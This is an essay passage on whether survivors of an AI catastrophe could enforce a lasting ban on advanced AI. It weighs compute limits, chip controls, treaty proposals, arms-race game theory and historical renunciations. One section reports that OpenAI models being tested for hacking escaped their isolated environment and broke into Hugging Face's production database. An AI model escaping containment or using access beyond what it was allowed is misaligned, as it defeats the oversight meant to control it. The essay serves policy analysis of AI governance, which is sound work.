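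Developers usually know the most about the risks and gain the most from a favourable answer. They should supply the evidence, but someone with no stake in the result needs access to the raw data and the skill to interpret them. The proposed supersonic rule only partly meets this standard. Each operator would choose how to prove compliance and, once the FAA approved its method, would not need permission for individual flights. The FAA has been ordered to make America the leader in supersonic flight, so it is not disinterested. But anyone living under the route can hear a boom, and a university with microphones could measure its pressure. The public could not check recombinant DNA research this way, so it mattered that the NIH published its records for critics to read. Outsiders would find it even harder to check a claim that AI can now be built safely.

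Whoever checks the claim also needs the power to restore the ban if the claim proves false. The FAA could withdraw its approval from an operator, and the NIH could have tightened its guidelines again. Either step would be easiest before airlines had bought fleets or companies had built factories that depended on the new permission. The best time to demand strong evidence is therefore before lifting the ban, when the people who want it lifted still need the regulator's consent.

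## What a ban on AI would have to control

A ban on AI would have to apply to the things people need to build or run an AI system, because no measurement shows in advance whether a system will be dangerous. By contrast, the FAA can limit sonic booms directly, because anyone with a microphone can measure them.

Suppose an AI system has caused a catastrophe and no hostile AI remains in control. Several societies survive with some industry, including power stations and working computers, and they agree that nobody should build advanced AI again. What they need to forbid depends on how people make it. Developers train a system by processing enormous amounts of data on specialised chips, which adjust billions of numbers called weights. The finished weights are stored in a file, and anyone with that file and a suitable computer can run the system. Developers call the amount of calculation "compute"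 and measure it in operations. Using more compute in training usually produces a more capable system.

### Research, training, chips, models and computers

A ban on research would disturb daily life least. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would restrict work that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, improves AI chips, or helps people evade monitoring. Research on medical diagnosis or new materials could continue. Scientists would still lose some freedom and would argue about which research the ban covered.

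A breach would be hard to detect, because a few people with ordinary computers can do useful research in private. Scher and colleagues therefore propose tracking researchers. They estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000, with perhaps hundreds critical to the most advanced work, so interviews and employment records could reveal a large secret programme. Survivors of a catastrophe would have fewer experts to track but might not know who they were.

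A ban on large training runs would leave existing models in use, so people would lose only future improvements. A large run needs thousands of chips, a steady supply of electricity and heavy cooling, all of which are hard to hide. Chips also have to exchange data much faster in training than when they run a finished model, so inspectors could limit training by allowing only slow connections between chips, while people kept using existing models.

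If countries banned AI chips altogether, they would also lose most of their ability to run existing models on a large scale. They could still make chips for phones and machinery, because AI chips are easy to recognise by their unusually large, fast memory and specialised circuits. A factory making AI chips would be the clearest sign that someone was breaking the ban.

Running existing models would be much harder to stop than training new ones. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that developers may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a leading model but only a few to run it. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable disk. Developers make many copies during training, and nobody has found a way to prove that every copy is gone. Survivors who complied would give up medical advice, translation and programming help when trained people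 were scarce. An informant or a workshop's suspiciously good work might expose a breach, but little would be visible from outside.

A ban on all computers would be the simplest to state, because nobody would have to argue about which chips it covered. It would also be by far the most expensive, since hospitals, power grids and factories depend on computers. It would be easy to spot new computer factories but not old machines in cellars. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try.

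None of the narrower bans would be enough for long on its own. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explains that AI improves through better methods and data as well as more compute, so progress would continue if governments controlled only chips. If they controlled only research, anyone with enough chips could still train a larger system using known methods.

### Why chips are the easiest point of control

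Advanced chips come from very few places. According to Scher and colleagues, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. Only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). The concentration is not complete, because China is building its own supply chain, but inspectors could still watch a few factories instead of millions of computers, much as the Tokugawa shogunate watched gunsmiths.

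A state that captured a chip factory might not be able to run it. It would need extremely pure silicon, special chemicals, spare parts from companies that might no longer exist, and engineers who know from experience how to keep a long series of delicate steps working together. Barnett points out that new manufacturing processes have taken decades to mature. Scher and colleagues think that if governments shut down the existing chips and their supply chain, a country might need a decade or more to build what advanced AI requires. Their estimate is for a country in today's world economy. Survivors of a collapse would probably need longer, because they would also have to rebuild the industries that supply chip factories.

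Existing chips are a more immediate problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips, of which researchers have traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. They expect further work to leave about a million unaccounted for. A catastrophe would destroy some chips but also many of the records. Owners usually replace AI chips after a few years, partly because better ones become available, so salvaged chips might remain useful for much longer. A ban on making chips would therefore also require a search for old ones.

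The protection would weaken as industry recovered. Societies would want chips for radios, machine tools and telephones, and people trained to make simple chips could later make better ones. Engineers would have old chips to take apart and would know that advanced chips could be made. If better methods reduced the compute needed for dangerous AI, cruder chips would be enough. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that secret chip factories would then become feasible, though still larger and easier to find than the computing sites they supplied.

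During its early decades, a ban might hold only because nobody could build advanced AI. Those years would not help us estimate the annual risk of reversal once people could. If survivors were unable to build it for sixty years, the ban would first be tested in the sixty-first, and by then most of those who had agreed to it would be dead.

We have no case of a ban that lasted until no one could break it and was still in force when people regained that ability. Ming China still had private shipyards, and Italy could always order reactors from abroad. The Inughuit did lose the skill of building kayaks, but they had never decided to give it up.

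### How a compute limit wears away

Most detailed proposals for halting AI would limit the compute used in training. But better methods achieve the same result with fewer operations. If methods improve by a factor of g each year, a capability that needs C operations today will need C/g^t after t years.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated g by placing 179 models on a single scale of capability, using their scores on 38 tests. To estimate how much compute alone raises capability, they compared models within families that one developer had trained in the same way but with different amounts of compute. The best models were improving by more than their extra compute could explain, and they attributed the rest to better methods. Their central estimate was that the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year.

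At that rate, a capability that needed 10^26 operations would need only about 1.3 × 10^22 five years later (10^26/6^5). The proposals often measure computing power in H100s, which are widely used AI chips made by Nvidia. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the speed Scher and colleagues give for the chips, sixteen would take about 200 years to perform 10^26 operations but only nine days to perform 1.3 × 10^22.

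The table shows what happens to the same capability at other rates of improvement.

| Compute needed falls each year by a factor of | Operations needed after 5 years | Years until 10^24 is enough | Years until 10^22 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.2 × 10^17 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 1.3 × 10^22 | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| 3 | 4.1 × 10^23 | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 1.1 | 6.2 × 10^25 | 48 | 97 |
| 1.01 | 9.5 × 10^25 | 463 | 926 |

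The sixfold figure is very uncertain because it rests on only three families of models, across which the estimates ranged from no improvement to a factor of 50. A different way of choosing the best models gave a factor of nine. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an earlier range of two to six. Ho and colleagues also assume that methods improve equally fast at every scale, but warn that gains may be larger for runs of 10^25 operations than for runs of 10^21. If so, the computing needed for smaller runs would fall more slowly than the table suggests.

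Hardware improves too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives an estimate that the compute a dollar buys grows about 1.3-fold each year. Combined with a sixfold yearly improvement in methods, this would cut the cost of the same capability by a factor of nearly 29,000 after five years.

Progress could be far slower after a collapse. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* points out that researchers need compute to test their ideas and that few people can push the field forward. The sixfold estimate comes from a period when companies were hiring heavily and the compute used for the largest models was growing about fivefold a year. Survivors would have less compute and fewer researchers, and a ban on research would end open funding and publication. No one has measured how fast methods improve under such conditions. But at 10% a year, a capability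 that needed 10^26 operations would need only 10^24 within half a century. Even at 1% a year, a limit meant to last a thousand years would have to be tightened repeatedly.

Surviving papers would give anyone who broke the ban a head start. Suppose developers used 10^26 operations to train the system that caused the catastrophe, then kept publishing better methods at the sixfold yearly rate for two years before the catastrophe happened. Anyone who could follow those papers would need only about 2.8 × 10^24 operations to train an equally capable system. Some of the skill would have been lost when the researchers died, but published code preserves more of a method than a written description does.

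Surviving models would be a greater problem, because a limit on training would not stop people from running a model that already exists. A model can also help train another, passing on some of the benefit of the compute used to train it, so Ho and colleagues left models trained this way out of their estimate. A polity with a good surviving model might therefore need much less compute than the table suggests. If the model could also do AI research, a shortage of human experts would matter less.

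The recovery of industry might matter more than either. Suppose a society can at first gather at most 10^20 operations of compute a year, which one H100 could perform in a little over a day, and that this limit doubles every three years. If methods didn't improve, the society would reach 10^26 operations a year in about 60 years. If methods also improved by 10% a year, it would reach the equivalent in about 42. In this example, a ban on research would delay the danger by about 18 years, but only control of the chips could postpone it indefinitely.

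### What the current proposals would prohibit

The most detailed proposal for a halt is the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Koopmanschap and Barten compare the limits it would set with those in three other proposals from 2025: *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*.

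| Proposal | Training forbidden above | Approval or monitoring required above | Largest computing site without a licence or monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 operations | 10^22 operations | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | Not set | Not set |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 | 10^25 | about 100 H100s |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 | 10^25 | about 1,000 H100s |

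The strictest and loosest limits on training differ by a factor of a thousand, a gap that progress at the sixfold rate would cover in less than four years. A high limit would therefore have to come down quickly unless the treaty also slowed research. The draft by Scher and colleagues would restrict research, let officials change the limits as methods improved, and limit further training of existing models to 10^23 operations. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the limits should not affect most household computing, since one H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer computers.

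A lower limit covers more of the dangerous work but is harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can reliably identify sites of about 10,000 H100s or more, which use 10 megawatts and need conspicuous cooling equipment. In the one study they rely on, a computer program that classified satellite images found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. A site of 1,000 H100s has the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel, but could perform 10^24 operations in about twelve days. A hundred H100s fit in a shipping container. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their limit of 16 would be hard to enforce, and rely on sales records, police work and informants to find small sites.

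Under the draft, governments would have 120 days to move every larger group of chips into declared sites, and would update a register of them every 90 days. Inspectors would have continuous access to the sites, and officials would track new chips from the factory onwards. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the owners would have to switch them off. A government would have 24 hours to admit inspectors to a suspected secret site, and each country could face up to 20 such inspections a year.

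The other three proposals depend more on technical controls. Al Ramiah and colleagues would cap chip production and fit chips with a lock that an authority must periodically renew. *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* both include switches for turning chips off remotely, and *Keep the Future Human* would also require developers to supply mathematical proof of what they had trained. Koopmanschap and Barten find that neither *Keep the Future Human* nor the proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues includes measures for locating hidden sites. This is a serious gap, because locks and proofs are useless for chips that nobody knows about. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the technical controls that international proposals require do not yet exist in adequate form.

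The proposals also differ in their penalties. Scher and colleagues would start with diplomacy and sanctions but allow sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes as a last resort, even against countries outside the treaty. *A Narrow Path* relies on strong national regulators, who could stop training, revoke licences, prosecute individuals and dissolve companies, as *Local detours on a narrow path* describes.

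Some proposals use other limits or stop short of a halt. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to permanently ban superintelligence in the United States, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). His office's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines the banned systems by their abilities, such as matching humans across a broad range of tasks. This definition addresses the danger more directly than a count of operations, but inspectors can't test an ability until somebody has built the system. The bill would also pause advanced development until a new regulator had set rules. Stoll reports in *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Superintelligence Ban With ‘Corporate Death Penalty’* that individuals would face up to 20 years in prison.

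In March, Sanders had already proposed a moratorium on new data centres through a U.S. Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). According to LegisLetter's *S. 4214*, the moratorium would apply to densely packed or liquid-cooled sites above 20 megawatts, and the bill would ban exports of chips for AI data centres to countries without comparable rules. Electricity use is easier to measure from outside a site than the number of computing operations, but more efficient chips could perform more operations within the same power limit.

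*New AI safety treaty paper out* summarises a proposed treaty that would require audits and close oversight above a compute threshold, without an outright ban. Israel National News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI called in November for limits on development and common safety standards.

### Provisions that need strong states

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues puts the United States and China in charge, as the first members of a council that must agree unanimously before it orders an inspection or changes the treaty. This makes sense while those two countries lead in AI and can put pressure on most others. If a catastrophe broke up either country, it might have nobody to represent it on the council. Barnett expects an agreement to become harder as more countries develop AI and fewer align with either power. A collapse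 could also create many more independent governments.

Detection also depends on strong states. Scher and colleagues rely on satellites and intelligence agencies, and suggest that each declared site should be within twelve hours' travel of an airport with scheduled international flights. Survivors might have none of these. But a steady load of one megawatt, which is unremarkable among today's commercial buildings, could stand out on a small grid that rations electricity. An inspector would still need permission to see the grid's records, or an informant who had seen them.

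Controls built into chips would require an industry that could make or modify chips. Sanctions and export controls would have little effect on a polity that had learned to live without trade. The threat of military strikes depends on the enforcers being stronger than the violator. Among several weak polities, the one that recovered first might be both the most able to build AI and the hardest to stop.

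Some measures would still work in a poorer world. Governments could exchange resident inspectors, give asylum to informants and dismantle any chip factory they found. They could also destroy AI chips and stop making them, a stricter policy that Scher and colleagues considered but did not recommend because they wanted to keep the benefits of existing AI and thought that governments could monitor the chips. Survivors with few working chips and no satellites might reasonably choose differently. Inspectors can confirm that a factory is in ruins much more easily than they can determine what a working chip is calculating, but somebody would have to keep checking for as long as the ban lasted.

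## Whether survivors would keep a ban on AI

A ban on AI would need people willing to search for old chips, watch factories and do without the technology for generations. We can't survey these people in advance, but most predictions of what they would do depend on a few claims about how people treat dangerous technologies, and we can compare each claim with the closest historical case. The match is often poor, because no past renunciation of a technology followed a disaster that killed a large share of humanity, and hardly any had to hold nearly everywhere to be useful.

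### The completion conjecture

The broadest argument that a ban would fail is that people eventually build whatever they can. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, calls a version of this the technological completion conjecture. He suggests that unless scientific and technological work effectively ceases, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. In his view, neglecting a technology only delays it, because researchers may reach the same capability by another route, or general progress may make the neglected route so easy that "even a tiny effort will succeed". With AI, that progress would come from the ordinary chips and mathematics that survivors wanted for other purposes.

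Bostrom describes two ways the conjecture could be false. First, a capability might be physically possible but too difficult to reach, however long people tried. That can't apply to the AI systems that caused the catastrophe, since somebody had already built them. Second, people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even though research in general continued. A permanent ban on AI would be an example, so citing the conjecture as proof that a ban must fail assumes the conclusion. The conjecture also sets no date, so a ban that held for two thousand years and then failed would be consistent with it. Bostrom adds that people who obtain a capability may never use it. Japan and Germany could build nuclear weapons but have not.

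The argument depends on somebody making the effort, and Sandberg gives a reason to expect this in *Differential Technology Development*. Any large population contains a few people who want what the rest have rejected, and better tools let smaller groups get it. He reviews attempts to control technologies from recreational drugs to human cloning and concludes, "None of the bans have been watertight." In his view, bans tend to work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible equipment, when few people want it, or when one authority decides. They tend to fail when people can develop it cheaply and out of sight, when the rewards are high, or when many parties have a say.

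By these standards, a ban on AI would start with one strong advantage, the scarcity of chips, but would gradually lose it. No single authority would enforce the ban unless one government ruled the others, as the Tokugawa shoguns ruled the lords. Surviving models would be even harder to control. The closest precedent is encryption software. The United States tried to limit its spread in the 1990s and largely failed, because people could easily copy code and send it abroad. Large AI models are also easy to copy, but unlike encryption software, they need powerful chips to run.

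### Rivals who share a fear

If one polity rebuilt AI, it could endanger all the others, and each might suspect another of doing so in secret. This looks like the prisoner's dilemma that faces states with banned weapons. Katja Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, thinks people assume too readily that AI is a race of that sort. In her simple arms race, building costs one unit, and a player who builds while the other does not takes everything the other has, worth ten. Each side does better to build, whatever the other does. She then supposes that if either player builds, there is some chance of a disaster that destroys what both of them own. With a chance of 50%, one player can expect these scores:

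| | Other side abstains | Other side builds |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain | 0 | −10 |
| Build | −1 | −6 |

A player who expects the other to abstain should now abstain too, and a player who expects the other to build should build.

The players' choices depend on how dangerous they think AI is. In the same game, each side should build whatever the other does if it puts the chance of disaster below 45%, and neither should ever build if it puts the chance above 90%. Survivors might well start above 90%. If respected engineers later persuaded the survivors' great-grandchildren that the chance had fallen to 30%, which would still be an appalling risk, the polities would be back in an ordinary arms race.

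Grace invented these numbers, and she points out that human extinction would be far worse than ten times the cost of a research project. Suppose a disaster means a loss of 100 instead of 10. A player who trusts the other to abstain will then build only if the chance of disaster is below about 8%. But a player who is sure the other is building should still join in unless the chance is above 90%, as before, because joining in affects only who wins if there is no disaster. Remembering a worse catastrophe would therefore strengthen a ban among polities that trusted each other, but it would do little once that trust was gone. This assumes that a second project adds no danger. If it does, joining in becomes less attractive.

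Racing may be the wrong response even to a rival who is racing. In one of Grace's more detailed models, unsafe AI has a 7% chance of causing doom, the rival puts all its effort into speed, and half of a player's safety work also benefits the rival. Under these assumptions, the player does best to give up the race and work only on safety. Grace admits that these models are crude, but they show that rivalry alone does not necessarily make rebuilding rational.

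The Soviet biological weapons programme is the closest historical case, because many Soviet officials cheated on the ban believing that the Americans were cheating too. They also expected to control what they made. Survivors would have seen AI harm the people who built it, so a society that remembered this would have less to gain from cheating than the Soviet Union thought it had. This difference would shrink as the memory faded, and a society that came to believe it could control AI would be in much the same position as the Soviet officials.

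### What AI would be worth to a poor world

A world that had lost half its people would be short of doctors, engineers and teachers, and a single model could do part of the work of many of them. Shortages have led governments to relax much less important restrictions. Sandberg lists Canada's ban on margarine from 1886 to 1949, which owed much to lobbying by the dairy industry. The Canadian government suspended the ban in 1917, when butter was scarce, and restored it only in 1923. Within weeks of the invasion of Ukraine, Belgium likewise decided to keep running two reactors that it had planned to close.

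But poverty would also limit what AI could do. A model's advice does not produce fertiliser, fuel or antibiotics, and people would have to supply its electricity and maintain its chips. For the first few decades, survivors might gain more from a working tractor factory. As industry recovered, AI would become more useful and easier to build. The temptation to break the ban would therefore be greatest long after the catastrophe, when few witnesses were still alive.

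People have sometimes passed up very large benefits for long periods. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws lessons from Jeffrey Heninger's studies of solar geoengineering (reflecting sunlight away from the Earth to cool it), nuclear power, and human challenge trials (deliberately infecting volunteers to test a vaccine). The table gives the estimates AI Impacts published in 2023.

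| Technology | Estimated benefit forgone | Restraint began | Who or what held it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | 1974 | Scientists and campaigners who opposed experiments |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | 1964, 1987 or 2011, depending on the country | Political decisions, and local opposition that grew into national movements |
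| Challenge trials | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives in the COVID-19 pandemic | 1974 | Ethics boards |

These figures are rough. In its account of the lessons, AI Impacts puts the loss from delaying the trials at many thousands of lives and "billions or trillions of dollars", a far wider range. It also acknowledges that nobody knows who could have collected the benefits, and calls this the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation. A vaccine maker would have earned little from most of the lives an earlier vaccine saved, and a country that cooled the climate would have paid for something that mostly helped others. But a society that rebuilt AI could keep much of what it gained, so it would face a stronger temptation than the total value alone would imply.

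The ethics boards held out partly because of how people assign blame. The public blames officials who approve a harmful trial, but gives them little credit for a good one and rarely notices the deaths that a refusal causes. An AI inspectorate could develop the same caution. But survivors without a doctor might know very well what the inspectors were denying them, whereas a vaccine that arrives a month late is an abstract loss to most people.

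### After the last witness

Caution after the Czech floods lasted about a generation, and Austria's rejection of nuclear power became a custom, helped by frequent reminders from abroad. If an AI ban worked, there would be no new accidents to remind people of the danger. But most people who settled by the Vltava had lost nothing to the last great flood, whereas a catastrophe that killed half of humanity would leave empty cities, and nearly every family would have lost someone. That memory could well outlast one generation, though we have no case from which to estimate how much longer it would last.

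Professions can preserve a lesson after the public has forgotten it. Between 1932 and 1972, American health officials observed several hundred Black men with syphilis at Tuskegee, Alabama, deceiving them and withholding treatment. In 1974 Congress passed a law that established ethics boards for medical research. Few of today's researchers were working when the study ended, but each new one must satisfy a board. According to AI Impacts, opponents of challenge trials, in which volunteers are deliberately infected, still cite Tuskegee. The boards have kept researchers cautious but have not enforced a complete ban, and at least 60 challenge trials took place between 1970 and 2018. A ban on AI might have to be stricter, because even one forbidden project could be enough to cause a disaster.

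A profession can also drop a taboo quickly. Climate scientists largely avoided geoengineering until 2006, when the Nobel laureate Paul Crutzen argued in a leading journal for studying it. AI Impacts reports that the number of papers on the subject grew more than twentyfold within two years. Opponents could still block outdoor experiments, so the restraint on using the technology outlasted the taboo on studying it. A ban on AI would be less secure if researchers dropped their taboo in the same way, because research alone would reduce the computing power needed for a dangerous system.

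Sooner or later somebody would announce that engineers now knew how to build AI safely. Biologists got their own rules relaxed with a similar claim, but they could test it on mice in a sealed laboratory. Barnett points out that nobody can tell what abilities an AI system will have before it is trained, and that developers may recognise a dangerous threshold only after crossing it. The claim might still be sincere, or even correct, since engineers might have had a century to study what went wrong without racing anybody. But if the ban covered research, they would have done few of the experiments that could support the claim, and the people judging it might never have seen an AI system. Both groups would need the tacit knowledge that comes from experience with real systems.

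### How often people hold back

One reason to think a ban could last is that people have declined many technologies before. Maas has gathered about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment. In his essay for Verfassungsblog, he notes that many people at the time thought some of these technologies were inevitable. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up "death dust", radioactive material meant as a weapon. The physicist Edward Teller's design for a ten-gigaton bomb, some 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, was never built. States also abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they had begun or considered.

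This record is better than a pessimist would have predicted, but an AI ban would have to do better. Most nuclear weapons programmes ended, yet nine countries have the weapons. According to AI Impacts, the risks of most past technologies grew with the amount in use, so two power plants were about twice as worrying as one, whereas a single powerful AI system might endanger everybody. If so, restricting AI as successfully as nuclear power has been restricted would not be enough.

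Grace argues against inevitability on the grounds that people make real choices about technology and that the economic forces they face are weaker than most people think. She lists valuable technologies that people have slowed down for reasons of safety or ethics. For example, American regulators blocked human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year, from the 1970s until the 2000s. Progress can be slow even without such concerns. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to make a drug from it until 1939, although bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year.

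These examples are good evidence that a profitable technology can be delayed for years or decades, but much weaker evidence that it can be delayed for centuries. Once a team took penicillin seriously, it reached patients within a few years, and regulators eventually allowed the vaccine trials. Grace was arguing mainly for slowing AI down, and for that purpose a thirty-year delay would be a success.

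Genetic changes to human beings are a better comparison because countries with quite different cultures have avoided them without an explicit agreement, and China imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies. Grace thinks making such changes would make a country more competitive. Sandberg attributes the similar restraint on human cloning to very low demand. He is probably right, since cloning gives most parents nothing they want. If low demand also explains much of the restraint on gene editing, neither technology is much evidence about AI, which more than a billion people were using by 2026.

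Grace also doubts that a ban needs a treaty. Almost nobody eats sand, because almost everybody knows it would do them no good. If building AI really meant probable death, accurate information could be enough to stop people. People also avoid wearing Victorian dress in the street, even if they find it beautiful, because it would be strange. A taboo on AI could begin with the knowledge that AI was deadly and survive as a convention. But the convention against Victorian dress works if most people follow it, whereas an AI ban would also have to restrain the few who enjoyed defying it.

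### What a catastrophe would change

Survivors would have two advantages that earlier societies lacked when they gave up a technology. Everyone would have suffered from AI, and nobody could return to it without first rebuilding an industry.

If rival countries had all suffered in an AI catastrophe, each should find it easier to believe that the others feared AI too. The nearest comparison is poison gas, which soldiers on both sides breathed in the First World War. Their armies still prepared to use it again. But gas caused only a small share of the deaths in that war, and some officers thought it had been useful. Few survivors of an AI catastrophe would have reason to think that AI had helped their side.

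In 1946, after a war that had killed more than sixty million people, governments tried to renounce nuclear weapons. The American financier Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority take control of all dangerous atomic work and that the United States then give up its bombs. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first. The plan failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), which reviews the lessons writers on AI have drawn from that period, finds that a new technology can briefly expand what is politically possible, but that researchers mostly treat Baruch's failure as a warning. According to one study it reviews, rivals will never think a proposal fair if it locks in one nation's lead.

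Atomic bombs had harmed neither of the governments whose agreement mattered most, and had helped one of them win the war. An AI catastrophe, by contrast, would leave no such winner. But a society that still had working chips or an AI model would be in much the same position as the United States in 1946. If the ban let it keep them, even for safety research, the others might well refuse to join.

Secrecy would do less to maintain a ban on AI than the lack of an industry would. Scher and colleagues cite the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as a precedent for restricting AI research. The act makes certain nuclear information secret from the moment anybody creates it. It is still in force after eighty years, but nine other countries have built the bomb in that time. Restricting materials and key components worked better, as Sandberg notes, because making a bomb requires difficult engineering.

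The need to rebuild would also change Maas's assessment. He thinks unilateral restraint was easier when a technology took long and uncertain development with no profitable uses along the way, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. He found these features missing or weak for AI in 2022. After a catastrophe, public aversion would be intense and redeveloping AI would take a long time. But the work would be profitable throughout, because each improvement in chips would also produce better radios, telephones and machine tools. Survivors could therefore regain most of the ability to build AI without anybody deciding to, whereas Italy needed a decision to build reactors, and every attempt gave opponents something to vote against.

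AI Impacts gives a reason the delay might still be long. Manufacturers usually learn to make things more cheaply as they make more of them. From about 1970, opposition and regulation reduced the number of new nuclear plants, so builders had fewer chances to learn. Costs stayed high, which discouraged further building. A ban on AI chips would similarly limit manufacturers' chances to learn the skills specific to making those chips, but not the skills also used to make other chips.

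For some decades there would also be no AI companies, investors or employees to campaign for repeal. Denmark had no reactor owners either, but business groups eventually campaigned against its ban, and a revived computer industry might do the same. But clerks, translators and others whose livelihoods depended on the absence of AI could lobby to keep the ban, since they would benefit from it as Canadian dairy farmers benefited from the ban on margarine.

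### The response to the incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. The test environment was supposed to be isolated, but City & State PA (2026) reports that the models got onto the internet and broke into the production database of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI disclosed this on 21 July, and in August a coalition of 15 states demanded more transparency from the company.

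California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state's attorney general accuses the company of knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards and calls it a public nuisance (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up profits from the risky models. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified, and that it has strengthened its safeguards.

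Public worry about AI was widespread that autumn. In an October poll, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, and 8% said too slowly (Ortutay and Sanders 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About eight in ten said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found in September that Americans wanted to slow AI development, not stop it. President Trump resisted even a slowdown because he feared China would gain an advantage.

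Congress had not acted by early December. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three more ambitious proposals, still pending on 4 December, that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a draft, would allow limits on how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. None of the three would ban AI altogether. The White House had moved somewhat faster, giving the leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

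Companies were meanwhile trying to influence the law. Some of their leaders called for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. But *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that a draft bill Anthropic was circulating among lawmakers was much weaker than an existing bill and might make it harder to stop the release of a dangerous model.

These events show that a frightening incident with little physical harm can lead to lawsuits, bills and demands for caution within five months without making a society give up AI. Politicians also soon cited a foreign rival as a reason to continue. But the events are a poor guide to what would follow a catastrophe, because nobody is known to have died in the break-in, hundreds of millions of people went on using AI every week, and the companies had the money and influence to shape new laws. A catastrophe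 could destroy the companies, cut off users' access and perhaps eliminate the rival too. Nuclear accidents also differed greatly in their effects, and public opinion of nuclear power recovered much faster after Three Mile Island than after Chernobyl.

### Agreeing on the cause

The cause of the July break-in was clear because OpenAI kept records and announced what its agents had done. After a catastrophe, the records might be gone and the company's staff dead. An epidemic designed by an AI system could look natural or like an enemy's weapon. If AI systems provoked a war, survivors might blame the country that fired first rather than AI. Outside scientists had to wait 13 years before they could investigate the anthrax deaths in Sverdlovsk, even though the laboratory was still standing.

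Survivors who accepted that AI was involved could still disagree about what had gone wrong. Some might blame the people who had used it and ban only them from using it, while others might blame one company's bad design and want a better one. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned about a threat to human survival, but they worried much more about people using AI to harm others. If survivors started with the same assumptions, many would be inclined to blame the people who had used the AI.

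But the public does not always choose the narrower explanation. AI Impacts notes that Chernobyl was a strong reason to design reactors responsibly, yet many people concluded that nuclear power should end altogether. A clear story about machines that killed billions might likewise lead people to reject AI entirely, whether or not investigators could prove it. For a ban to last, though, survivors nearly everywhere would have to accept that story. A society that blamed its neighbour for the catastrophe would have little reason to give up AI, and some reason to want it for defence.

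### Whether a permanent ban would be desirable

People who thought the ban mistaken would be less willing to enforce it, so how long it lasts depends partly on whether it is a good idea. Maas notes that philosophers concerned with the distant future have generally wanted humanity to develop advanced AI eventually. Safe AI might bring great wealth and scientific progress and help prevent other catastrophes, and on some moral views AI systems could matter in their own right. He thinks giving up advanced AI permanently could still be justified if the chance of ever making it safe were astronomically small.

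Suppose that people without AI face a 0.02% risk of extinction each year from other causes, and that safe AI would remove this risk. Suppose also that AI rebuilt now would have a 20% chance of destroying them, which leaves an 80% chance of survival. If a century of careful research would cut that danger to 10%, waiting raises their chance of survival to about 88%. If a second century would cut it only to 9%, waiting the extra century lowers their chance to about 87%. If the danger never fell below 20%, a permanent ban would give them a better chance than rebuilding AI now of surviving the next thousand years, but not the next two thousand.

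The example covers only survival. During the wait, people would also die of diseases that AI might have cured, and survivors of a collapse would have many such diseases. Some critics also fear that enforcing a permanent ban would require a worldwide police state. But Bostrom warns against assuming that greater technological ability always makes life better, and people who had lived through the catastrophe would already be wary of that assumption.

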